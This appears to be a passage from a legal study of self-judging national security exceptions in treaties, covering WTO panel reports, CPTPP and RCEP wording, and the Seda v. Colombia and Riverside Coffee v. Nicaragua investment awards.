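Bernard Borrel, a French judge who was advising Djibouti's justice ministry, died there in 1995. Djibouti's investigators concluded that it was suicide, but a French investigation later treated the death as a possible murder. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for the French case file under the two countries' 1986 convention on help in criminal cases. A French investigating judge refused the following February, saying that the file contained intelligence documents and that handing it over would harm France's fundamental interests.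 Before the Court, France relied on the convention's self-judging exception for sovereignty, security and other essential interests.

The Court agreed that this wording gave France very considerable discretion, but held that France had to exercise it in good faith, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires for every treaty. It then checked whether France's reasons were of a kind that the clause allowed, and whether the official who refused had the power to do so under French law. The refusal met both conditions. Djibouti asked why France could not have sent at least part of the file, and the Court accepted the judge's explanation that intelligence material appeared throughout it. The Court did not decide for itself whether disclosure would have harmed France.

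France lost on a different point. Another article of the convention requires a state to give reasons for any refusal, and French officials had given Djibouti none. The Court declared this a breach but did not order France to hand over the file. No self-judging words qualified the duty to give reasons, so the Court could enforce it strictly, even though it would review the reasons only lightly. A drafter who gives one party wide discretion can add a duty to give reasons without reducing that discretion.

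### Stating an interest and showing a plausible link

Like the Court, the Ukraine panel based its review of Russia's own judgment on good faith, which it drew from the Vienna Convention. It asked more of Russia than the Court had asked of France, by making two demands.

One requirement was that Russia state its essential security interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine. Otherwise a government could protect its farmers or steelmakers by calling their interests a matter of security. A brief statement will do if the emergency is close to war, because the interests are then obvious, but a member relying on an emergency further from armed conflict has to be more specific. Russia never spelled out its interests, although it did refer to the security of its border with Ukraine. Since there was armed conflict in Ukraine, the panel called this "minimally satisfactory".

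The panel also required a plausible link between the restrictions and those interests. Russia would fail this test only if the restrictions were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that it was implausible that Russia had adopted them to protect its security. The panel did not ask whether the restrictions worked or whether milder ones would have been enough, because those questions concern necessity.

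Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that Russia had imposed them in direct response to the agreement taking effect, but called this "only a partial explanation", since Ukraine's turn towards the European Union was connected with the events that led to the emergency. The 2014 restrictions were more simply linked to the emergency, because they stopped foreign goods from evading import bans that Russia had imposed in response to sanctions over Ukraine.

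So a measure can pass this test even if the government also had an economic motive for it. Good faith concerns what the government believed, which a panel cannot observe directly. The panel can compare the measure with the stated interest and infer bad faith if the two are unrelated. This catches crude pretexts but will miss many mixed motives. Russia, which had denied that the panel had jurisdiction, called the outcome "well-balanced" when WTO members adopted the report.

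### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

Of the four reports, only the one on Saudi Arabia found that a measure failed the plausibility test. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The break harmed beIN, a sports and entertainment company based in Doha. That August a broadcaster called beoutQ, operating from Saudi Arabia, began pirating beIN's programmes. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose security exception uses the same words as GATT's for wars and emergencies.

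The panel found two breaches. Saudi Arabia's "anti-sympathy" measures against people who expressed support for Qatar had kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights in court. The Saudi authorities had also failed to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ, despite evidence of piracy on a commercial scale.

Saudi Arabia said that cutting all ties was "the ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Qatar objected that a government could then create its own excuse by breaking off relations, and Japan, a third party, called the argument circular. The panel relied on the break together with similar action by several other states and repeated accusations that Qatar supported terrorism. It took no position on whether the accusations were true. This does not fully answer the circularity objection, because the breaks and the accusations all came from Saudi Arabia and the states that acted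 with it.

Saudi Arabia described its interest as protection from "the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar found this too vague. The panel thought it sufficient because the statement was mainly meant to provide a benchmark for judging the measures. The panel then applied the plausibility test to each breach separately.

The restriction on Saudi lawyers was a fairly easy case. Saudi Arabia had a general policy of ending contact between its people and Qataris, and had already banned Qatari nationals from entering the country. It was not implausible that this policy would also stop Saudi lawyers from acting for a Qatari company. Saudi media had announced the anti-sympathy measures the day after the break in relations. The panel did not ask whether allowing a sports broadcaster to have a lawyer would endanger anyone.

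The same policy of ending contact with Qataris could not explain why the Saudi authorities did not prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ. Prosecution would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with beIN or any other Qatari. UEFA (European football's governing body) and BBC Studios had already sent the authorities evidence. The piracy also harmed companies from countries outside the quarrel. The panel found no rational connection between the policy and the failure to prosecute, and it rejected the defence on this point.

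The contrast shows that the test can defeat a bad claim. It also shows that a government can make the test easier to pass by describing its policy broadly, because the panel compared each measure with the policy that Saudi Arabia had described. The United Arab Emirates, which had also cut ties with Qatar, told the panel that plausibility set "a very low bar". The report has little formal authority, because Saudi Arabia appealed to the Appellate Body when it could no longer hear cases, and WTO members never adopted the report. Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022, after the two countries restored relations.

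### Finding facts when a government withholds them

A member may also have secrets that bear on its defence. Russia cited Article XXI(a), which lets a member withhold security information, when it declined to explain its measures further. Ukraine replied that a member could not use the paragraph to escape its burden of proof. The panel found the public evidence sufficient, so it did not have to choose between them. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, note that no panel has expressly defined how the right to withhold information affects review.

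Other panels have also managed without secret material. Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar during their case, so the panel had WTO staff pass documents between them. It drew on an official announcement by the Saudi Press Agency, letters from sports bodies and a technical report on the piracy. In the Hong Kong case, the United States addressed the merits only in answer to the panel's questions. That panel found most of what it needed in American statutes, an executive order and State Department reports, some of which counted against the American defence.

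The Hong Kong panel placed the burden of showing an emergency on the member that relies on the exception. On that approach, a member can keep information secret under Article XXI(a), but it may lose if the public evidence is too weak to show an emergency.

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues object that even when a member may act can depend on privileged information. Suppose a government learns from an intercepted message that its neighbour is planning an attack, and blocks fuel exports the same day. It may be facing latent armed conflict, which is part of the Ukraine panel's definition, but have no evidence it can safely show a panel. None of the four disputes tested this problem, and both emergencies that panels recognised had already been reported in the newspapers. The objection is therefore strongest for threats that only the threatened government can see, and a trigger that outsiders can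 observe largely avoids it.

In 1982, GATT's members agreed to inform each other "to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures taken for security reasons. They made this commitment subject to Article XXI(a), so a government can still withhold information it considers too sensitive. Ukraine pointed out that Russia had not notified any of its transit restrictions under the 1982 decision.

### Does a vague trigger just hand the discretion to the reviewer?

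If nobody can say exactly how much tension makes an emergency, a panel deciding the question may have nearly as much freedom as the member would have had. The record gives this objection some support. The Ukraine panel's "heightened tension" sounds less demanding than the Hong Kong panel's near-breakdown in relations, although the Hong Kong panel thought the two definitions reflected a similar understanding. The European Union, which supports review by panels, saw significant signs of an emergency over Hong Kong, but the panel found no emergency. Governments have not supplied a definition either. Argentina and Nicaragua both proposed interpretations of the phrase during the trade negotiations that created the WTO, but neither proposal succeeded.

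The United States told the Hong Kong panel, as Singapore had argued in the Ukraine case, that whether a situation is serious and requires action is "inherently subjective". The panel replied that people disagree about whether a day is warm, but a thermometer gives them a common scale. It said relations between countries also fall on a scale, from friendship to complete breakdown, and an emergency lies near the breakdown end.

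The comparison is of limited help, because a thermometer can show that a room is at 17 degrees but not whether that is cold. The panel had to choose the point at which an emergency begins, and it did so without a numerical scale. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2023) adds that the panel treated a breakdown as a point in time and did not address how long one must last.

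Still, it matters who holds the discretion. A member that decides for itself whether the trigger exists gains by finding that it does, while a panel has no stake in the answer. A panel must also hear both sides, deal with the evidence and publish its reasons. Critics can then attack those reasons, as they have with the Hong Kong report, but they have much less to examine when a government merely announces an emergency.

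The discretion is also smaller than the objection implies, because most situations do not lie near the dividing line. Armed conflict in a neighbouring country clearly qualifies and a worldwide surplus of steel clearly does not, so neither requires an exact cut-off. Hong Kong was the difficult case. For doubtful claims, the panel there also required the member to explain more the further the situation was from war, a rule much like the Ukraine panel's on stating interests.

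Drafters can narrow the discretion further by defining the trigger more precisely. In the grain clause, "harvest failure" leaves a reviewer to decide how bad a harvest must be. If the clause instead required a harvest at least 30% below the average of the previous five years, the reviewer would mostly be checking figures. But the threshold would also make the clause rigid, because a country whose harvest was 28% below that average could not use the exception, even if nearly all of the loss was in one hungry province.

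## How does CPTPP-style wording change the division?

A drafter who finds triggers too vague or too rigid can leave the trigger out. Deleting "During a harvest failure" from the grain clause would let a country take any measure that it considers necessary to protect its essential food supply, even in good years. The security exception in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) also has no trigger. Eleven Pacific countries signed that trade agreement in 2018, and Britain has since joined.

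### Article 29.2 beside GATT Article XXI

The CPTPP's eleven original members took their exceptions chapter from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States signed but never ratified. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade publishes the chapter online as *Exceptions and General Provisions*. Article 29.2 of the chapter resembles GATT's security exception in most respects, but omits GATT's list of the circumstances in which the exception applies.

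| Element | GATT Article XXI | CPTPP Article 29.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response and necessity | "any action which it considers necessary" | "measures that it considers necessary" |
| Interest | "its essential security interests" | "its own essential security interests" |
| Listed facts | Nuclear material, military supplies, war or other emergency | None |
| Duties concerning international peace | Action under the United Nations Charter, with no self-judging words | Measures the party "considers necessary" to fulfil such duties |
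| Secret information | The member "considers" disclosure contrary to its security interests | The party "determines" that it is |

CPTPP Article 29.2 limits neither when a party may act for its security nor the means it may choose. Because it has no list of circumstances, a reviewer has no separate trigger to establish. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues observe that GATT does limit when a member may act, but not the means.

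The CPTPP's wording could have changed the outcome of two WTO disputes. Under its Article 29.2, a panel could not have rejected the American steel tariffs or the Hong Kong marking rule for lack of an emergency. It would have had to ask whether the United States honestly believed an essential security interest was at stake and whether the measure was a plausible way to protect it. A government can probably meet that test for steel, which its navy needs, even if excess capacity is not an emergency. Saudi Arabia would probably still have lost the dispute over the pirate broadcaster, because its defence failed the plausibility test.

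Removing the list also weakens good-faith review. The Ukraine panel used the emergency to decide how precisely Russia had to state its interests and whether its measures were plausible. A panel applying Article 29.2 would have to rely on the government's own account of the interest.

The article lets a party rely on its obligations concerning international peace or security. The party judges what it needs to do to fulfil such an obligation, but a panel could decide whether the obligation exists, for instance by reading a Security Council resolution. A party that relies on its own security needs no such obligation, so this question doesn't arise.

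Elsewhere in the same chapter, the drafters wrote conditions that an outsider can check. Article 29.3 lets a party restrict payments and capital transfers during serious balance-of-payments difficulties or the threat of them, and that trigger contains no self-judging words. The restrictions must not exceed what the circumstances require, and the party must notify the others within 30 days. They may normally last no more than 18 months. If the party extends them and more than half of the parties object in writing that the extension fails certain conditions, the extending party must withdraw or correct the restrictions within 90 days.

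Article 29.6 divides the judgment differently. New Zealand may take measures it "deems necessary" to give Maori more favourable treatment, provided it does not use them for arbitrary or unjustified discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. A panel may decide whether such a measure is inconsistent with another party's rights, but it may not interpret the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Maori chiefs. Because Article 29.6 limits how New Zealand may use these measures, the lack of a comparable condition in Article 29.2 is probably deliberate.

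### From American investment treaties to the CPTPP

Garg's *The National Security Exception in International Trade and Cybersecurity* describes this formula as GATT's chapeau without the qualifying conditions. That is a fair account of its effect, but the wording has a different origin. The 1956 treaty in the Nicaragua case covered measures for international peace and security and measures to protect a party's essential security interests, without requiring a war or emergency for either. The United States used the same pair in its 1991 investment treaty with Argentina, and both treaties lacked only the words "it considers".

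*Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (Bahmaei and Sabzevari, 2022) dates the change to 1992, when a protocol to the US-Russia investment treaty described the security exception as self-judging. The 1998 US treaty with Mozambique put the self-judging words into the exception itself, and agreements with El Salvador, Bahrain and Jordan followed within two years.

In November 2004 the United States completed a new model investment treaty, a template for its negotiators, that included the formula in Article 18. According to USTR's *U.S. Model Bilateral Investment Treaty (BIT)*, the model was substantively similar to the investment chapters of the trade agreements the United States had concluded since 2002. The 2012 model kept Article 18. Article 29.2 of the TPP mirrors it, as Gibson points out in *"Essential Security" for the United States in TPP and Beyond*. After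 the United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, the remaining countries suspended a number of provisions that American negotiators had wanted, but kept the security exception.

American officials had earlier described limits that the formula does not contain. In documents sent to the Senate with a 1997 investment treaty with Jordan, which Gibson quotes, they explained that security measures would include action in wartime or a national emergency, and that any other action must have a "clear and direct relationship" to the party's essential security interest. A CPTPP panel would probably give this explanation little weight, because one government gave it to its own legislature about a different treaty, and tribunals in the Argentine cases refused to rely on similar American documents.

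Garg finds that GATT's wording, rather than the CPTPP formula, remains the most common in trade agreements. Self-judging exceptions of some kind have nevertheless spread widely in investment treaties. Bahmaei and Sabzevari count 148 investment agreements since 2005 that contain one.

### Who decides what counts as an essential security interest?

Under GATT, a panel that accepts a member's account of its security interests can still check whether one of the circumstances listed in Article XXI(b) exists. CPTPP Article 29.2 has no such list, so the main remaining limit is the meaning of "essential security interests", and the scope of the exception depends largely on who defines that term.

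Garg thinks a government may classify any interest it sees fit as an essential security interest and then adopt any measure it considers necessary. Gibson expects arbitral tribunals to decide which interests qualify. She mentions a Vietnamese vice-minister who reportedly thought the TPP exception could protect state-owned enterprises in the defence sector. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, suggested that governments might invoke the exception to demand backdoors into encrypted communications. Gibson writes that investors and governments would have to guess at the exception's scope until a tribunal ruled on such claims.

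The grammar supports Gibson's reading. In "measures that it considers necessary", the party's judgment applies to "necessary", and the security interests appear later as what the measures protect. If the drafters had also wanted to let the party decide what those interests are, they could have written "what it considers its essential security interests". The words "its own" do not have that effect, because they only distinguish the party's security from the international peace mentioned just before. The word "essential" would also add very little if a party could call any interest essential.

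Garg's reading has some support in the Ukraine report, because GATT's chapeau is worded almost identically and that panel largely left members to define their interests. A panel of trade lawyers is also poorly placed to rank a country's security concerns. But the Ukraine panel still interpreted the phrase and required good faith.

The same approach would suit Article 29.2. A tribunal would interpret "essential security interests", and the party would decide honestly which of its concerns fall within that phrase. If an island country treated its only undersea data cable as an essential security interest, a tribunal would have little reason to disagree, but it could still reject the same claim about the price of butter. This gives tribunals less to decide than Gibson expects.

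Bahmaei and Sabzevari call a clause partly self-judging if the party judges only necessity, and fully self-judging if it also judges the interest. They classify some American clauses as fully self-judging because of a footnote that the CPTPP lacks, so by their test CPTPP Article 29.2 is only partly self-judging. They add that tribunals have recognised such broad security interests that the two kinds of clause differ little on this point.

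Garg also concludes that a dispute settlement body would lack jurisdiction to hear a complaint from a state harmed under such a clause. This does not follow from the text, because nothing in Article 29.2 excludes the article from the agreement's dispute procedures.

### Closed lists, examples and added conditions

Other treaties keep "it considers necessary" but change the words around it. Article 1.5 of the 2018 economic partnership agreement between the European Union and Japan keeps GATT's list, with the item on war and emergency unchanged, and adds fusionable materials, the production of arms and the supply of services to the military. Bahmaei and Sabzevari cite the article as an example of a partly self-judging clause, but their quotation stops just before the list, the part that gives a reviewer the most to check.

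The 2018 investment treaty between Belarus and India also has a list, but introduces it with "including but not limited to". A measure that matches none of the items can therefore still qualify. A tribunal might use the examples to interpret "essential security interests", reasoning that other interests should resemble them. Unlike a GATT panel, though, it could not reject a measure merely because it fell outside the list.

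A list needs a phrase such as "including" before its items can be read as examples. Gibson calls the items in the Canada–China investment treaty examples of security measures, but in the text she quotes, they directly follow "its essential security interests", with no "including". On the Ukraine panel's reasoning, they would be conditions that a tribunal could check.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries, words its exceptions in several ways. Its general security exception follows GATT but adds action taken to protect critical public infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A panel could check whether a system qualifies and whether the measure was meant to protect it. But countries always have power grids, so this item does not limit when a government can act.

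Article 12.14 of RCEP, reproduced in DFAT's *Electronic Commerce*, bars a country from requiring foreign businesses to keep their computer servers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. The article has two exceptions.

Under the exception for public policy, a government may adopt a measure that it considers necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. A footnote confirms that the implementing party decides whether the measure is necessary, but does not cover who decides whether the objective is legitimate. The government also must not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and this condition has no self-judging wording. Suppose a government requires hospitals' foreign suppliers to store patient records locally. It may decide for itself that privacy requires local storage, but it may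 not exempt suppliers from one country without a good reason.

The exception for essential security has no such condition, and it ends with the sentence "Such measures shall not be disputed by other Parties." *RCEP's Airtight Data Localization Security Exception* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2021) reads this as preventing other governments from objecting even in bilateral talks.

The difference between the two exceptions matters less at present because Article 12.17 excludes the electronic commerce chapter from dispute settlement. Governments that disagree must consult each other in good faith, and can then refer the matter to RCEP's Joint Committee. The parties must reconsider the exclusion in a general review of the agreement, after which formal dispute settlement will apply between those that agree to it. A panel could then check the condition on discrimination, but the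 ban on disputing security measures would remain.

| Clause | What the party decides | What a reviewer may check |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP Article 29.2 | Necessity, and which of its concerns are essential security interests | The meaning of "essential security interests"; good faith |
| EU–Japan Article 1.5 | The same | The same, and whether a listed item applies |
| Belarus–India Article 33.1, without its annex | The same | The same as under the CPTPP, with the list only as a guide |
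| RCEP Article 12.14, public policy | Necessity | Whether the objective is legitimate; discrimination; disguised trade restrictions. No panel has power over these yet |
| RCEP Article 12.14, security | Everything, in practice | Nothing, since other parties may not dispute the measure |

Drafters can also add a duty that does not depend on any emergency, and Gibson recommends notification. Under the investment treaty between Japan and Peru, for example, a party taking a security measure must tell the other which sector the measure affects, which obligations it departs from and the legal authority for it. The party must give this notice before the measure takes effect or as soon as possible afterwards. A tribunal could easily check whether the notice arrived and what it contained. Eichberger notes that some recent investment treaties forbid a party to apply the exception arbitrarily. Article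 29.2 of the CPTPP contains neither duty.

### Clauses written to stop good-faith review

Some governments have added wording meant to remove even good-faith review, and Eichberger calls the result reinforced self-judgment. The United States and India began the practice in the mid-2000s.

The American version is a footnote, which Eichberger traces to the 2006 trade agreement with Peru. It also appears in agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea, attached to an exception worded like the CPTPP's. Under the Korean version, given in International Trade Administration's *Exceptions* (2023), if a party invokes the exception in investor arbitration or in a dispute between the two governments, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The tribunal can still decide whether the exception was invoked, but on a literal reading it cannot reject the defence if it was. Colombia invoked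 its version against an investor, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v. Colombia* (2024) describes the footnote as suggesting "a barrier to judicial review".

Bahmaei and Sabzevari nevertheless argue that good-faith review survives. A party has to invoke the exception, and in doing so it exercises a treaty right, which international law requires it to do in good faith. They also cite a 2012 US Congressional Research Service study, according to which each government would expect the other to apply the Korean exception in good faith. Finally, they argue that a treaty cannot abolish good faith without undermining the rule that makes treaties binding.

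These arguments support a duty of good faith better than they support a tribunal's power to enforce it. A government that invokes the exception dishonestly may well breach that duty. But the two governments can still agree that no arbitrator will rule on the breach, and "shall find" is a natural way to express that agreement. The expectation that the 2012 study describes, like the one about NAFTA, does not authorize a tribunal to depart from the footnote.

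The footnote's implications for treaties without it are less clear. It begins "For greater certainty", which suggests that it only clarifies what the exception already meant. If so, the CPTPP's exception might be just as immune from review. But the investors suing Colombia pointed out, in a submission available on italaw, that only some American treaties with this exception have the footnote. The United States and Peru had already accepted it, and Australia had agreed to a similar one with South Korea in 2014. All three then signed the TPP, whose exception has no such footnote. The omission is reasonable evidence that Article 29.2 leaves room for good-faith review, though the three countries may have thought the footnote unnecessary.

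India puts its version in annexes, letters or joint notes, and its wording has become stricter. The annex to its trade agreement with Malaysia, reproduced in Eximguru's *Non-Justiciability of Security Exceptions*, makes a party's security decision non-justiciable when an investor sues, so no arbitral tribunal may "review the merits" of it. A lawyer could argue that good faith is separate from the merits and so remains open to review.

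The annex to the Belarus–India treaty leaves much less room for Bahmaei and Sabzevari's argument that invoking the exception is itself open to good-faith review. It bars tribunals from reviewing "any such decision", without mentioning the merits. The bar covers the decision to invoke the exception, whether the party makes it before or after arbitration begins, and applies even when the tribunal is assessing damages.

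The Indian annex does not specify what a tribunal must conclude about the claim. A tribunal that cannot examine the defence might dismiss the claim, or it might be unable to make any finding, as the 1986 GATT panel was. The American footnote avoids this uncertainty by prescribing the finding.

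## Do tribunals still test facts when the treaty lists none?

Two investment tribunals have ruled on exceptions worded like the CPTPP's. One reviewed Colombia's use of such an exception in 2024, and the other reviewed Nicaragua's in 2025. Only the exception Colombia used also had the American footnote. Neither treaty listed circumstances that had to exist for the exception to apply, yet both tribunals looked at the facts.

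### Seda v. Colombia

Angel Seda, an American who had already opened a hotel in Medellín, planned Meritage, a luxury hotel and housing complex near the city. Before they finished buying the land, the investors commissioned a study of its past owners. They also obtained a certificate from the Attorney General's office stating that the property was not under investigation.

A convicted drug trafficker, Iván López Vanegas, had owned the land through a company until 2004. In 2014 he complained to prosecutors that he had lost it through extortion. Prosecutors seized the land in 2016 under a law on property connected with crime. Seda and eight other investors challenged the seizure in Colombia's courts. In January 2019, while that challenge was unresolved, they began an ICSID arbitration under the trade agreement between the United States and Colombia, claiming more than $255 million.

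Colombia first relied on the agreement's security exception in February 2022, in its last written submission before the first hearing. The investors objected that this was too late. The tribunal allowed the defence because the treaty set no deadline, and because more written submissions and an extra hearing gave the investors a fair chance to answer it.

Under the footnote to the exception in Article 22.2(b), a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" once a party invokes it. Colombia mainly argued that invoking the exception made the matter non-justiciable. The United States took part in the case to comment on the treaty and supported Colombia against its own citizens. It said it expected its treaty partners to act in good faith but had not authorised tribunals to check whether they did. When the tribunal asked what an investor could do about an arbitrary use of the exception, the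 American representative had no specific process in mind and suggested turning to the investor's home government, which in Seda's case was the United States.

The tribunal in *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (ICSID, 2024) held that it could review Colombia's use of the exception. It reasoned that governments know how to exclude review when they want to, and cited the India–Singapore letters. Colombia itself had signed a declaration with India in 2009 that called such decisions "non-justiciable". The tribunal also thought that a footnote requiring it to "find" something gave it a role, so the exception could not apply automatically. Finally, it pointed to the danger for investors if a government could escape its obligations without scrutiny. It accepted that states may agree to that, but said they must do so explicitly and unambiguously.

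Colombia had some support in the negotiating record, where an American negotiator had said that use of the exception was "not subject to court review". But the tribunal treated the record as, at best, conclusive evidence of what only one of the two governments had intended.

### A light review of the seizure

The tribunal called its good-faith review "light-touch" and borrowed the plausibility test from the WTO's Ukraine report. Colombia said its security interest was fighting organised crime, money laundering and drug trafficking. The investors replied that Colombia had earlier called the same aim public welfare and had simply relabelled it. The tribunal accepted Colombia's explanation that criminal investigations develop over time and later discoveries can raise new security concerns.

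The investors also denied that the seizure had any plausible link to that interest. They said the authorities had accused them of no crime and had left the alleged criminals' profits alone. The tribunal found the link plausible because of the land's history. The land had gone through at least ten transactions between 2004 and 2007, and in 2014 it had become part of an investigation into property linked to a member of the Oficina de Envigado, a criminal organisation. The tribunal considered it irrelevant that another measure might have served Colombia's aim better. It added that it would have struggled to see a link if the seizure had been entirely unconnected with the action against organised crime in place, time and the people involved.

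The investors' best argument came from Colombia's forfeiture law, which protects people who buy property in good faith. They said Colombia could not honestly define its security interest in a way that ignored this protection. The tribunal conceded that Colombia might have had to explain itself if the investors' good faith had been undisputed. But Colombia disputed it, and the question was before its courts.

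The tribunal therefore found that the exception applied. This placed the seizure outside the treaty, so the tribunal dismissed the claims without deciding whether Colombia had treated the investors lawfully. The investors could still seek compensation in the Colombian courts. According to IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception*, the two sides split the arbitration's costs of about $1.9 million and each paid its own legal expenses. The investors had put their total costs at about $21 million.

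Seda and his fellow investors argued that the exception let Colombia keep the land but did not excuse it from paying for it. The tribunal answered that it would have ordered compensation for an unlawful seizure anyway, so on their reading the exception would have changed nothing. The Nicaragua tribunal later rejected a similar argument. If a measure passes the good-faith test under such a clause, the investor gets nothing under the treaty.

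### What was left for the footnote to do?

Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back?* (2025) argues that the tribunal weakened the footnote. On this view, "shall find that the exception applies" shows clearly enough that the two governments wanted no review, even though other treaties use even clearer wording.

The criticism is strong. The tribunal applied the test that WTO panels had applied to a clause with no footnote, and it would apparently have reasoned the same way and reached the same result without the footnote. That is hard to reconcile with the presumption, which the Ukraine panel relied on, that every part of a treaty has some effect.

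The tribunal answered that the words "For greater certainty" make the footnote only a clarification. A clarification can be redundant, but this one clarifies what a tribunal must find, and the tribunal accepted that the finding had "a defined outcome". It is hard to see how the outcome can be fixed in advance and also depend on a test the government might fail.

The demand for explicit wording is a better defence of the award, because investors have no part in drafting the treaty and, without review, only their own government's goodwill protects them against a dishonest use of the exception. Still, the tribunal required very explicit wording. It could have given the footnote a smaller role, for example by reading it to bar the tribunal from deciding what counts as an essential security interest but not from reviewing the state's honesty. Instead it interpreted the term itself, as an interest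 vital to the state's main functions and concerned with protection from threats.

Völkerrechtsblog also objects that the tribunal promised a light review but then examined the land's ownership history, which was a question for the merits. This objection is weaker because Colombia and the investors agreed that the land's history had traces of crime, and a tribunal cannot judge whether a link is plausible without knowing some facts.

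The ruling on the footnote did not change the result, because Colombia would also have won if the tribunal had accepted that it could not review anything. A later tribunal could easily take the other view. ICSID's notice *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* lists a hearing on annulment of the award in Washington on 4 and 5 May 2026. An annulment committee may cancel an award on a few limited grounds, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers, but does not decide the dispute again.

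### Riverside Coffee v. Nicaragua

Riverside Coffee, a Kansas company, owned a large plantation in northern Nicaragua, Hacienda Santa Fé, where it grew avocados and timber. In April 2018, a social security reform set off violent unrest across the country. By Nicaragua's count, 198 people died. In late May, after talks with civil society groups, President Ortega ordered the police to stay in their barracks, giving the order on live television.

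Armed groups occupied the plantation in June and July. Many of them were reportedly former contras, the rebels whose American support had led to the 1986 judgment. The police order ended in late July, but the government still avoided using force at the plantation. It negotiated with the occupiers and offered to relocate them, and the last of them left only in August 2021. By then the avocado and forestry business had been destroyed. Riverside blamed the government and at first claimed $644 million, later reduced to about $241 million, plus $45 million in moral damages.

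Nicaragua relied on Article 21.2(b) of DR-CAFTA, a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The article has the same wording as Colombia's exception but no footnote. Nicaragua argued that the exception covered the entire peaceful strategy, from the 2018 police order to the final eviction three years later. It accepted that the tribunal could review its good faith, so the two sides disagreed only about how far that review could go.

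In *Riverside Coffee, LLC v. Republic of Nicaragua* (2025), an ICSID tribunal held that "it considers" applied only to "necessary". Nicaragua could decide whether its measures were necessary, but the tribunal could still review whether Nicaragua had taken them "for the protection of" its essential security interests. The tribunal compared this with the Ukraine panel's ruling that a member does not decide for itself whether GATT's subparagraphs are met. The comparison is loose because DR-CAFTA has no such subparagraphs. The link between a measure and the interest it protects is also hard to separate from necessity, as in the grain clause, but the tribunal reduced this difficulty by reviewing the link only for good faith.

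Paragraph 271 of the award sets out a two-part test. First, the state must have invoked the exception in due time, so that other governments and investors knew that the treaty did not cover its measures. The tribunal decided that Ortega's televised announcement gave sufficient notice. Second, the measures must be "reasonably or plausibly related" to the security interests the state has named.

The tribunal applied the exception to the order keeping the police in their barracks because Nicaragua had a security interest in dealing with the unrest, the order was plausibly related to that interest, and the occupation of the plantation was part of the same unrest. But it refused to apply the exception to anything Nicaragua did about the plantation after the end of July 2018. It relied on Nicaragua's own statement that the nationwide unrest had subsided by then, although it acknowledged evidence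 that the situation "remained generally tense" until the end of the year.

The investor still lost, because the tribunal had to apply the treaty's ordinary rules to the later period and held that Nicaragua had shown sufficient due diligence in responding to the occupation, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* explains. The duty to protect foreign investors' property generally requires reasonable efforts, not success, so Nicaragua's slow negotiations could be lawful even without the security exception.

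### Did the tribunal add a trigger?

If a treaty's exception requires an emergency, it applies only while the emergency lasts. DR-CAFTA has no such requirement, but the *Riverside Coffee* tribunal stopped applying the exception once the unrest was over. Wolters Kluwer's *Riverside Coffee v. Nicaragua* concludes that measures must meet the requirements of good faith and are covered only while the security situation persists. If that is a general rule, tribunals apply a similar trigger even when the drafters left it out.

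EJIL: Talk! argues that plausibility always depended partly on timing, because a measure taken long after a threat has passed is unlikely to be a response to it. But the tribunal ended Nicaragua's protection as soon as the unrest subsided, even though tension continued, which is strict for a form of review meant to be lenient.

The tribunal was strict. In August 2018 a government could plausibly have believed that sending police against armed former rebels would restart the violence. Nicaragua had also told the tribunal that the unrest subsided in July but that the crisis continued until the end of 2018. Under the Ukraine panel's version of the test, Nicaragua would probably have kept its protection for at least a few more months.

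Even so, this was not a trigger like the one in GATT. A trigger applies whatever interest a government has in mind, and a government that cannot show an emergency loses even if it is honest. In the Nicaragua case, the unrest mattered because Nicaragua had cited it to justify its measures. A government that names a lasting danger may never face a comparable end date. Colombia's fight against organised crime had gone on for decades, and the tribunal in that case never had to ask when it would end. Wolters Kluwer mentions Huawei's arbitration against Sweden, which had excluded the company from a 5G frequency auction on security grounds. Concerns about who supplies a telephone network also have no particular end date.

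The tribunal also declined to read a testable factual condition into the exception. Riverside had argued that the exception merely repeated the general defence of necessity in international law, which requires a state to face "a grave and imminent peril" and have no other way to protect itself. Some tribunals in the Argentine cases had made that connection, and annulment committees later criticised them for it. The Nicaragua tribunal rejected the connection because the general defence excuses a breach of a treaty, whereas the security exception determines whether the treaty applies to the measure at all.

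The award is therefore better read as applying a plausibility test strictly over time. It gives only modest support to the idea that every self-judging clause contains an implied factual limit, since it depended heavily on what Nicaragua itself had said about the unrest. By contrast, the tribunal in the Colombian case compared its treaty with GATT and concluded that the open wording, without a list, gave a state broader freedom to identify its security interests.

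### What a drafter should infer from silence

Leaving the trigger out of an exception does not reliably stop tribunals from testing the facts. Nicaragua's exception had no trigger, and the tribunal still decided when the unrest had ended. The American footnote is not a safe solution either after the Colombian award. A drafter who wants to prevent such testing would do better to state that no tribunal may review the decision to use the exception, including whether the party made it in good faith.

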